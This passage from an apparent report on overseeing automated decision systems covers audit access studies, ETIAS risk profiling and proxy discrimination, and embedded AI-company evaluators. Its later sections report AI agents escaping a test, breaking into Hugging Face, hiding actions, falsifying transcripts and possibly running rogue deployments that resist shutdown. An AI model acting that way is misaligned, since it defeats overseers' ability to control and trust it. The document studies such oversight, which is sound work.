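| How many refusals were wrong? | Refused cases that the observer selects, and talks with the applicants | Which part of the process caused the errors |
| Do employees really check what the model sends them? | Private talks with staff, and records of time spent per case | How they work when nobody is watching |
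| Has the operator kept quiet about incidents? | Internal incident records and private talks with staff | Incidents that nobody wrote down |

Only the question about the operator's reported answer clearly requires access to the model's internals, so a council that oversees a benefits model should not spend months negotiating for access to its weights. An assessor of a large language model needs the internals more, because such a model can give false answers about itself or its task.

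### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies usually resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the extra access helps and whether more queries or computing capacity could substitute for it.

The researchers varied three resources together: access, data and compute. At the first level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. The second level added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and the third added its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. Data was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had. Compute was the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network used as the auditing tool.

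For each combination of the three, the researchers trained a probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings. Then they drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects a point with high access and few queries to a point with low access and many queries, an auditor with less access can get the same quality by making more queries.

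In their fairness experiment, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, to favour one of two groups to different degrees. Using 4 to 100 queries, the probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense, because the gap is a difference between outputs, which an auditor can already see.

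Access mattered far more in an experiment on tampering, where a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose swaps that reversed the answer but still looked plausible. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

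The probe did no better than guessing when it had only the model's yes-or-no output, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the one between them added almost nothing. The average was then about 0.69, so an auditor who could see every layer would still often miss a swap. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

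The last experiment was on detecting lies in language models' replies. It used four openly available models, instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers reached 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer reached 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.98.

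From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, a French company's model. Mistral was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A law that sets one level of access for all models could therefore require too much for some and too little for others.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, on a new test where models changed their answer when a user had harmful intentions. Training on more transcripts often made performance on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor with generous access could therefore report that a model is honest after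 checking only for kinds of lie it does not tell.

The study's limits are good reasons not to copy these numbers into a contract. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and the researchers trained them on invented data. The contour plots show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test examples, but a real auditor could not pick out that run without knowing the right answers. Goyal and colleagues also left out training data, incident records and conversations with staff, so the study can't show whether access to a hidden layer is more useful than access to case files.

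The broad pattern is still useful in negotiations. If a company won't open its model for a fairness audit, a large allowance of queries is probably an acceptable substitute, but it is a poor one if the auditor suspects the company of tampering with the answers.

### Operators' reasons and managed access

Companies resist access mainly to protect trade secrets and private data, and this concern is reasonable even for black-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out hidden features of a model, extract its training data, train a competing model or get around its safeguards. Public bodies also have security reasons to resist access. An armed force, for example, has to assume that an enemy wants to know how its targeting software can fail.

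Weapons inspectors face similar concerns and handle them with a procedure called managed access. It protects the operator's secrets while still letting inspectors answer the question they came to investigate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The inspected state can't refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals and their breakdown products, so a company can show that a tank holds no nerve agent without revealing the recipe for its pesticide.

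The inspected state may also limit inspectors to a set number of buildings that they choose, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

Much of this would work for software. An assessor could query a model in a room at the operator's offices and leave with the results but no copy of the model. A council could select refused benefit requests by case number, and DWP could remove the names before handing the requests over. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their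 systems.

They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This seems riskier, because the auditor would have to trust the summarising system and whoever set it up.

Managed access is harder to police with software than in a factory. An inspector can see that a cover has something under it, but an operator can delete rows from a data file without leaving a visible gap. The agreement should therefore require the operator to count everything it withholds and give a reason for each item. It should also let the observer choose the cases, as the treaty lets inspectors choose the buildings.

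Even the inspection model of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been tested less than its reputation suggests. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, so inspectors had practised managed access in exercises but had never used it with a government that had something to hide.

### Treaty, statute, goodwill and contract

Governments find access under a treaty the hardest kind to refuse openly, but they can still delay and restrict visits for years, as Israel has. The ICRC's treaty right covers detainees rather than software, although a delegate could ask detainees about a system that decides on their release.

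Statutes give deeper access to the technology, though mainly to regulators. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission can demand access through an interface or to the source code, appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and fine a company that refuses access.

The Act gives national authorities access to the documents and training data of high-risk systems, which include many that assess eligibility for public benefits. The authorities can demand source code only when tests and documents have not settled the matter, an arrangement that resembles managed access. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. An ethics council or a charity gets no comparable right, so its best route to access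 is probably to be appointed as one of the regulator's experts.

American state laws mostly require companies to disclose information or commission assessments, and a duty to disclose does not give an observer access. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law therefore required no report when OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

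In September 2026 California also adopted SB 1119, which covers children's safety with companion chatbots. Goyal and colleagues cite it as part of a trend towards mandatory audits and related assessments. In Illinois, an amendment to the Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. This notice does not give access to the system, but workers who know about the system can complain to an observer.

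Goodwill is the weakest basis for access. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A company that later shut out its auditor would not be breaking the law, though journalists and shareholders could still press it to keep its public promise.

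Most outside access to non-public material at AI companies depends on contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that companies negotiate these individually, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that the companies can strongly influence what assessors examine, when they examine it, and what they publish. OpenAI, for example, limited an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to seven agreed questions. But a contract can grant things that few statutes do, such as a view of a model's internals or private talks with engineers.

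*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) shows why access alone is not enough. It examines 12 evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model itself. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for models, data, money or computing power were at most partly independent.

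Adan and colleagues want evaluators to control their own priorities, methods and publication, and to be able to continue their work from one model release to the next. A council can write most of this into its contract with the operator. The right to continue is the easiest to overlook because it applies only after the first report. But if the company can end an assessor's access at any time, the assessor has a reason to keep that first report mild.

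## Reviewing an automated decision system before and during use

Once an oversight body has settled what it can access, it can start reviewing the system. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a good example because its ethics council began work years before the system was due to open. Under a 2018 EU regulation, people who can visit Europe without a visa will need permission before a short trip. The requirement will apply to citizens of more than 60 countries travelling to 30 European countries (Riehle, 2024, *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*). Frontex, the EU's border agency, hosts the ETIAS Central Unit, and each participating country has a National Unit. The EU's agency for large IT systems, eu-LISA, develops the software.

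The EU withdrew the late-2026 launch date for ETIAS in August 2026, and the system is still not running. Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, blames the delay on technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new biometric register of border crossings. УНІАН's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026) adds that the EU gave no official reason and that earlier reports also mentioned unfinished work on ETIAS itself. The president of the European Commission has since told governments to expect a launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*. In November the official website still gave no date, although Poland reportedly expects a launch between April and June (Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*).

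### How an application would move through ETIAS

The steps below follow the regulation and *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* by Statewatch, a civil liberties group critical of the project.

1. The traveller fills in an online form and pays €20. The questions cover nationality, place of residence, education and occupation, among other things.
2. The central system compares the form with police and migration databases, looking for a stolen passport, for example, or an earlier refusal of entry.
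3. It also searches the ETIAS watchlist of people whom governments or Europol, the EU's police agency, connect with terrorism or other serious crime.
4. A profiling algorithm, known as the screening rules, compares the form with a set of risk indicators.
5. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation by itself, usually within minutes.
6. If something matches, Central Unit staff check that the match is real. Staff at a National Unit then approve or refuse the application.

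The risk indicators are the most contentious part. Under Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation, the Central Unit can build them from age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. An indicator might pick out men in their twenties from one city who have no higher education. Each indicator must correspond to a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk that the Commission has specified.

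Under this design, a person makes every decision to refuse, but nobody reviews an application that produces no match. The Central Unit's check can clear a traveller who only shares a name with a suspect, but it does little for someone who matches an indicator because he lives in the city the indicator specifies. The National Unit must then assess him individually, and the regulation forbids it to refuse him automatically because of the indicator.

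That safeguard may be weakened. Statewatch cites a report by eu-LISA, according to which AI tools could handle the whole process of marking someone as a risk. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out using AI to identify risk criteria in a similar system for airline passengers, because the AI's opacity could deprive people of an effective remedy.

### The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board

Article 10 of the regulation created the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which first met in November 2022. Frontex's *ETIAS/EES* lists five seats, held by Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer, Frontex's Consultative Forum of outside organisations, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). No seat is reserved for travellers or their home countries.

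The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board regularly assesses how ETIAS affects fundamental rights, without waiting for a request. It sends recommendations to the ETIAS Screening Board, whose members come from the National Units, Frontex and Europol. Under Article 10, members of the Guidance Board can also attend the Screening Board's meetings and see its files, which is more access than many company councils have. The Guidance Board publishes an annual report.

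The Guidance Board's right to be consulted is weaker. The Central Unit must consult the Screening Board before it adopts, revises or deletes a risk indicator, and the Screening Board "may" then ask the Guidance Board for an opinion. Both boards only advise, so an objection to an indicator can pass through both and the Central Unit can still keep the indicator. The Central Unit also assesses its own indicators before and after use, so the Guidance Board mostly reviews those assessments.

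Frontex hosts the unit that writes the indicators, and its Fundamental Rights Office provides the Guidance Board's secretariat, according to Frontex's *The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*. The Board's deputy chair works in the same office, but the chair comes from Germany's data protection authority and most members have employers outside Frontex. This arrangement seems acceptable for a body that gives expert advice, but would be poor for one that had to rule against Frontex.

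### When a city stands in for ethnic origin

A proxy is a piece of information that lets a system sort people by a characteristic it doesn't record. ETIAS will not ask travellers about race, and the regulation bans indicators based on information "revealing" a person's colour, race, ethnic origin or religion, among other grounds. But a traveller's city of residence can be a proxy for race. The Guidance Board's first guidance note gives the example of a traveller from Detroit, where 80% of the population is African American. An indicator that used the city could expose this traveller to racial bias even if nobody involved knew their race.

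If an indicator flagged everyone from Detroit and nobody else in the United States, a Black American would be about 25 times as likely to be flagged as any other American. Using the Board's figure, the odds that a flagged person is Black would be 80 to 20, or 4. About 14% of all Americans are Black, which gives odds of 14 to 86, or roughly 0.16, and 4 divided by 0.16 is about 25. This assumes that applicants resemble the general population, which they may not, since people who can afford a trip to Europe are richer than average. Even so, the rule would come close to sorting by race without mentioning race.

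According to Statewatch, the Board listed nationality, country of residence and city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators. Yet Article 33 expressly permits indicators to be built from all three. Both positions can hold if the Board means that a permitted element becomes unlawful when it reveals race or ethnic origin in a particular case. The Central Unit would then have to check which population each indicator picks out. The check might raise no concern for a city with a mixed population, but it plainly would for Detroit.

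Removing the city from an indicator doesn't always solve the problem, because education and occupation can carry some of the same information. A reviewer should test the whole combination of attributes, for example by using census data to estimate the ethnic make-up of the people it would flag, as the Board did for Detroit, and comparing this with the make-up of all applicants. If the difference is large, the Central Unit should have to show that the indicator finds real risks and that a version without the suspect attribute finds far fewer.

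When ETIAS launches, Frontex would have trouble using statistics to justify an indicator based on a traveller's city of residence. The Entry/Exit System can identify travellers who overstay and records their nationality, sex and age, but not their city of residence. Statistics that connect a city to overstaying will exist only after ETIAS has collected application forms for some time. Until then, an indicator that uses a city would have to rest mainly on evidence from individual governments, which a reviewer should ask to see.

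Once the system is running, its own statistics could mislead the reviewer. The Commission may define risks partly from "abnormal rates of refusals" of travel authorisations in a particular group. For example, 2% of applicants from each of two cities might give good grounds for refusal. An indicator sends every applicant from the first city to manual review, but only one in ten from the second city is reviewed, for unrelated reasons. If staff spot every problem in the applications they review, they will refuse 2% of applicants from the first city and 0.2% from the second. The first city will then appear ten times as risky, which would seem to justify the indicator even though the indicator caused the difference.

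Overstay figures are less vulnerable to this loop because the Entry/Exit System should count every traveller. For refusals, the remedy is to have staff also review a random sample of unflagged applications, as a control group like the one at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). This would delay some travellers who would otherwise get an answer within minutes, but a small sample would be enough.

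### What the Board has examined so far

The Board's first annual report, which Riehle summarises, covers 2023. That year the members built up their expertise and advised on the screening rules, the watchlist and the procedures for handling applications. They consulted the Central Unit, the National Units and a working group on risk screening. FRA presented its project on discrimination in the screening algorithm. In 2024 the Board made recommendations on developing risk indicators and published the guidance note with the Detroit example, according to the Frontex Consultative Forum's *Twelfth Annual Report 2024*.

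The work has since become more specific. According to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, in June 2025 the members discussed the method behind the screening rules and the criteria for assessing indicators before use. In April 2026 they discussed evaluations before and after use. It is sensible to settle these subjects before launch, when Frontex can change a rule easily and without harming anyone.

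The Board couldn't examine live results because ETIAS has accepted no applications. There are no matches, refusals or appeals to sample, and no error rates. ETIAS also lacked a data protection impact assessment, the analysis of how a system could harm the people whose data it processes, as Frontex warned in a report covering April to September 2025. Frontex partly blamed the Commission, which had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. The postponement gives Frontex and the Commission time to finish the assessment and the guidance, and the Board would be right to ask for the assessment before anyone sets a new date.

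### A police committee in the West Midlands

A data ethics committee for the police in England's West Midlands, the region around Birmingham, reviews a series of projects, whereas the Guidance Board advises on a single very large system. The force and its elected Police and Crime Commissioner set up the committee in 2019. The force's data scientists send its outside members proposals that explain a tool's purpose, data and method. The members can support a proposal, request changes or more information, or advise the force to drop it, and they can ask to see the project again when results are available. The chief constable makes the final decision. The commissioner's office publishes papers and minutes, so outsiders can follow an ongoing disagreement.

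The committee's best-known case concerned Most Serious Violence, a model meant to predict who would commit a crime with a gun or knife. Wired reported in August 2020 that the developers had found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. They had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, but it was below 20% after they corrected the error. The committee unanimously opposed further development, and the police never used the model in operations.

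The case supports repeated review, because the error came to light after the members had first seen the project. It also shows how much the members depend on the developers. Part-time members reading a proposal could hardly have found a mistake in the training data themselves. They learned of it because the developers looked again and told them. A committee in this position should ask for an independent rerun of the main accuracy test before it supports operational use.

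The committee will probably need a new host, because the British government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

### Monitors at the border

The EU also has observers who watch what happens to people on the spot. Since June 2026, every member state has had to maintain an independent mechanism that monitors fundamental rights during border screening and asylum procedures at the border. Border screening consists of identity, health and security checks on people who arrive irregularly, and is separate from the ETIAS screening rules. CMS's *Monitoring Fundamental Rights at the Border* describes FRA's non-binding guide for governments on setting up these mechanisms.

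Monitors have quite strong legal powers. Under the EU's Screening Regulation, they carry out random and unannounced checks, and governments must give them access to relevant places, people and documents, including in detention centres. Monitors need a security clearance to see classified information. Some countries were far from having this oversight in place. The Frontex Consultative Forum found in 2024 that Bulgaria had no independent monitoring mechanism and had been without an ombudsman since April of that year.

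These powers give monitors only partial access to the software. A monitor can watch an officer run a security check, ask what the screen showed and request the file. This could reveal that officers treat every database match as proof or that they misread a common name. But the regulation gives monitors access to documents "insofar as such access is necessary" for their task, and it doesn't mention source code, test queries or system logs. A monitor who wants any of these will have to argue that they count as documents. And eu-LISA, which runs the central systems, doesn't answer to any one country's monitor.

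National monitors will see even less of ETIAS, because a traveller whom a National Unit refuses will normally still be at home rather than at a border post. The monitors can report to the Guidance Board any patterns they notice among people who do arrive, such as repeated false matches from the same database.

The experience of Frontex's own monitors suggests that it can take years to get in practice the access that the law grants. By the end of 2025, Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office had 52 monitors. That year they spent 1,576 days in the field and gained access to every area where Frontex operates, including land patrols in Serbia and vessels in Italy that had previously been closed to them. They can also use Frontex's operational databases, a power that national monitors would do well to ask for. But the Fundamental Rights Officer's annual report (Frontex, 2026) also records the office's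 concern that plans for 2026 operations restricted the monitors' mandate.

The office registered 112 complaints in 2025 and declared one admissible. It rejected most of the others because the alleged violation had not happened during a Frontex operation. A refused ETIAS applicant could easily face a similar problem. Frontex would have written the indicator, eu-LISA would have run the software, and a National Unit would have taken the decision, so each could fairly say that another body was at fault.

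### The order of the questions

Asking about purpose first can save a reviewer a lot of work, because a system's error rates hardly matter if it has no lawful purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised debts with an unlawful method of averaging people's incomes, and better code would not have made it lawful. For ETIAS the question is still open. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian rights group, has challenged Belgium's law implementing the system. The definition of a security risk is so broad that it includes threats to a country's international relations, and the EU's Court of Justice has to decide whether this breaks the rule that authorities may collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. The reviewer should also ask what the operator would do without the system, since requiring visas from everyone would burden far more people than ETIAS will.

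The reviewer next needs to know who supplied each record in the system's data, how old it is and how someone can correct it. Even a rule that works perfectly will stop the wrong person if a government never deleted an expired alert. Tracing a few dozen records back to their original documents helps, because summaries of data quality tend to leave out the strange cases.

The rules are worth reading only after that. The reviewer should see the actual indicators, the evidence for each, and the results of a proxy test. Frontex can fairly withhold the indicators from the public, as DWP does with its model's features, but not from a council whose members are bound to secrecy.

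A reviewer should examine error rates with particular care when a system looks for something rare. Suppose that 10 million travellers apply in a year and 10,000 of them pose a real risk. A rule that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 3% of everybody else would produce 8,000 correct flags and 299,700 false ones. About 97% of flagged travellers would be harmless, even though the operator could truthfully report that the rule catches 80% of real risks. If the false-flag rate were 6% for one ethnic group, harmless members of that group would be delayed and questioned twice as often as other harmless travellers. The reviewer should therefore ask for the false-flag rate in each group as well as the overall accuracy.

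False refusals are harder to count. A refused traveller never arrives, so nobody finds out whether he would have gone home on time. An independent official could re-decide a sample of refused cases without seeing the original decisions, and the reviewer could compare the results. The sample has to be reasonably large, because even if the reviewer finds no mistakes in n cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. With no mistakes in 300 refusals from one group, the rate for that group could still be about 1%.

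The reviewer examines human review after error rates because those figures are needed to judge it. If 97% of flags are false and staff refuse half of the people flagged, they are mostly following the machine. The time spent on each case and the share of matches that different officials reject also help show whether staff are using their own judgment. DWP's employees work blind, but National Unit staff can't because they have to know which match they are assessing, so ETIAS will need another check on their independence. Supervisors could mix in test cases whose correct answers they already know.

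The Guidance Board has done some of the reviewer's work on appeals. *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) describes the board's second guidance note, which covers clear reasons for a refusal, access to the file, and openness about any algorithmic profiling behind the decision. A refused traveller can appeal in the country that refused him. But few people will hire a foreign lawyer over a €20 permit, so a low number of appeals would be weak evidence that the decisions are right. The reviewer should read some refusal letters and check whether a traveller could tell from them what to dispute.

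The change log is the last item to review, but the operator has to start it before anything else. The Commission must review the specific risks behind ETIAS at least every six months, so indicators may change before a council finishes appraising them. For each change, the log should give the date, the reason, the person who approved it, and test results from before and after. A reviewer can then match a refusal to the rules in force that day and decide which of the earlier questions to ask again. A new age range may only require rechecking error rates, but the reviewer should restart the review if the purpose changes.

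Adding AI to ETIAS would justify a full new review, but the law may not require one for some time. Statewatch notes that the EU's AI Act exempts EU information systems in operation before 2 August 2027 until at least the end of 2030. If ETIAS opens when Poland expects, it will do so only weeks before the cutoff and will qualify for the exemption.

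## Examining systems inside an AI company

AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them to the public, so an outsider who tests only released products may miss the systems that matter most. An embedded assessor avoids this problem by working inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors with access comparable to an employee's. They observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff.

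### From a question to a finding

The work starts with an agreed question, preferably one where the evidence could support either answer. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for risks, is examining four claims at OpenAI. One is that, during internal use, models have not covertly tried to work against their developers' intentions.

To check a claim like this, an assessor would first ask for records of internal use, including any behaviour the company's monitors flagged and how staff responded. Monitors can miss things, so the assessor should also draw a random sample from the unflagged logs. The assessor can then test the model by recreating a suspicious situation, changing one detail at a time, and seeing whether the behaviour recurs.

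Interviews fill gaps in the records, such as why somebody closed a flagged case or which logs the company never kept. The oversight body should then report only what the evidence supports. For example, it could report that it found no attempts in 5,000 randomly chosen sessions from October, but it could not conclude from this that the model is safe.

### METR's report on four companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

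Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, public sources, and incidents companies had reported to it privately. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks to judge capabilities alone, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

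METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report that no company could veto. The companies received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. Like the ICRC's confidentiality, this arrangement probably encouraged openness.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against a company's efforts to shut them down. It says its broad access let it state this limit without the caveats that earlier projects needed. An evaluator testing only public models could hardly have done so, because a company might have been running a more capable model internally.

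METR acknowledges weaknesses in the process. A company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved the disclosures, so readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth dropped out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The four competitors probably would not have taken part otherwise, but these choices make the report a poor guide to which company is the most careful.

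### Six days at OpenAI

METR worked under much tighter limits when it investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI and METR agreed on the investigation on 29 July, and three people began work at OpenAI's offices that evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

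The seven agreed questions covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI added the question about the test. The agreement excluded the questions of whether other incidents fitted the same pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company was investigating itself.

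OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That is a sensible boundary for studying the attack, but OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company's 37-page account runs from before the attack to the days after it, while the 91-page outside analysis covers a much shorter period, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for the rest.

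The investigators' evidence improved with each visit. They began with about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned during a run. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were useful for studying it but of little use for estimating how common any behaviour was among all the agents. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in their material, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

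To check whether any transcripts were missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Councils could use the same check on a benefits system by drawing cases from the payment records and looking for them in the case files.

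The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who could explain things that the files did not. For example, the investigators thought for two visits that a recurring label in the messages meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They could not search the company's data systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this, but the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

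### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even if the average had been only one million, the full set would have held 1.3 billion. Someone who read 20,000 tokens an hour would have needed 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read it all.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the computing, which METR values at about $400,000, for free. Between the first and last visits, OpenAI also raised the processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

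The agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

The AI agents that wrote the summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that the summary had perhaps made the behaviour sound too concerning. A second opinion from the same model is therefore weak protection against this kind of error.

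The model doing the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it and it was partly reading about the misconduct of its own copies. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught one. They believed a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but said they could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. The report's counts of transcripts and messages therefore deserve more trust than its stories about individual agents, some of which nobody could verify by reading the full transcript.

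An assessor who has to rely on AI readers could at least measure how often they fail. People could read a small random sample of transcripts in full and compare their notes with the AI summaries. They could also slip in transcripts whose contents they already know. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's machines would avoid that problem, though it might be less capable.

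### The September pledges and the November agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI and give the evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of this work.

The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a critical article in Mother Jones, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes the announcements at length. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

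| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Systems and records | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Those OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | A first phase, with a second assessment under discussion | Samples of saved model versions, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records from that run | Researchers and engineers responsible for the work |
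| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | Those OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Continuing, with findings published along the way | Described only as "deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers, who are also its main audience |

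Apollo's assessment is much larger than the summer investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Six people working for four months put in about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three investigators of that incident. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but it can't choose the run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

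Goodfire seems closer to a contractor, since its findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI would need a different assessor to judge its safety impartially.

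The pilots fall short of the September pledge. Mowshowitz points out that they are brief, limit whom the assessors can talk to, and give no access to Slack, the company's internal chat. He adds that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that Anthropic names as one of the purposes of embedding assessors.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has gone further for at least one assessor. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the company announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams.

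Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of assessors. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Except for customer data, legally privileged material, and details of model architecture, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

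Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work but not the legal position, because METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't ask its regulator to leave.

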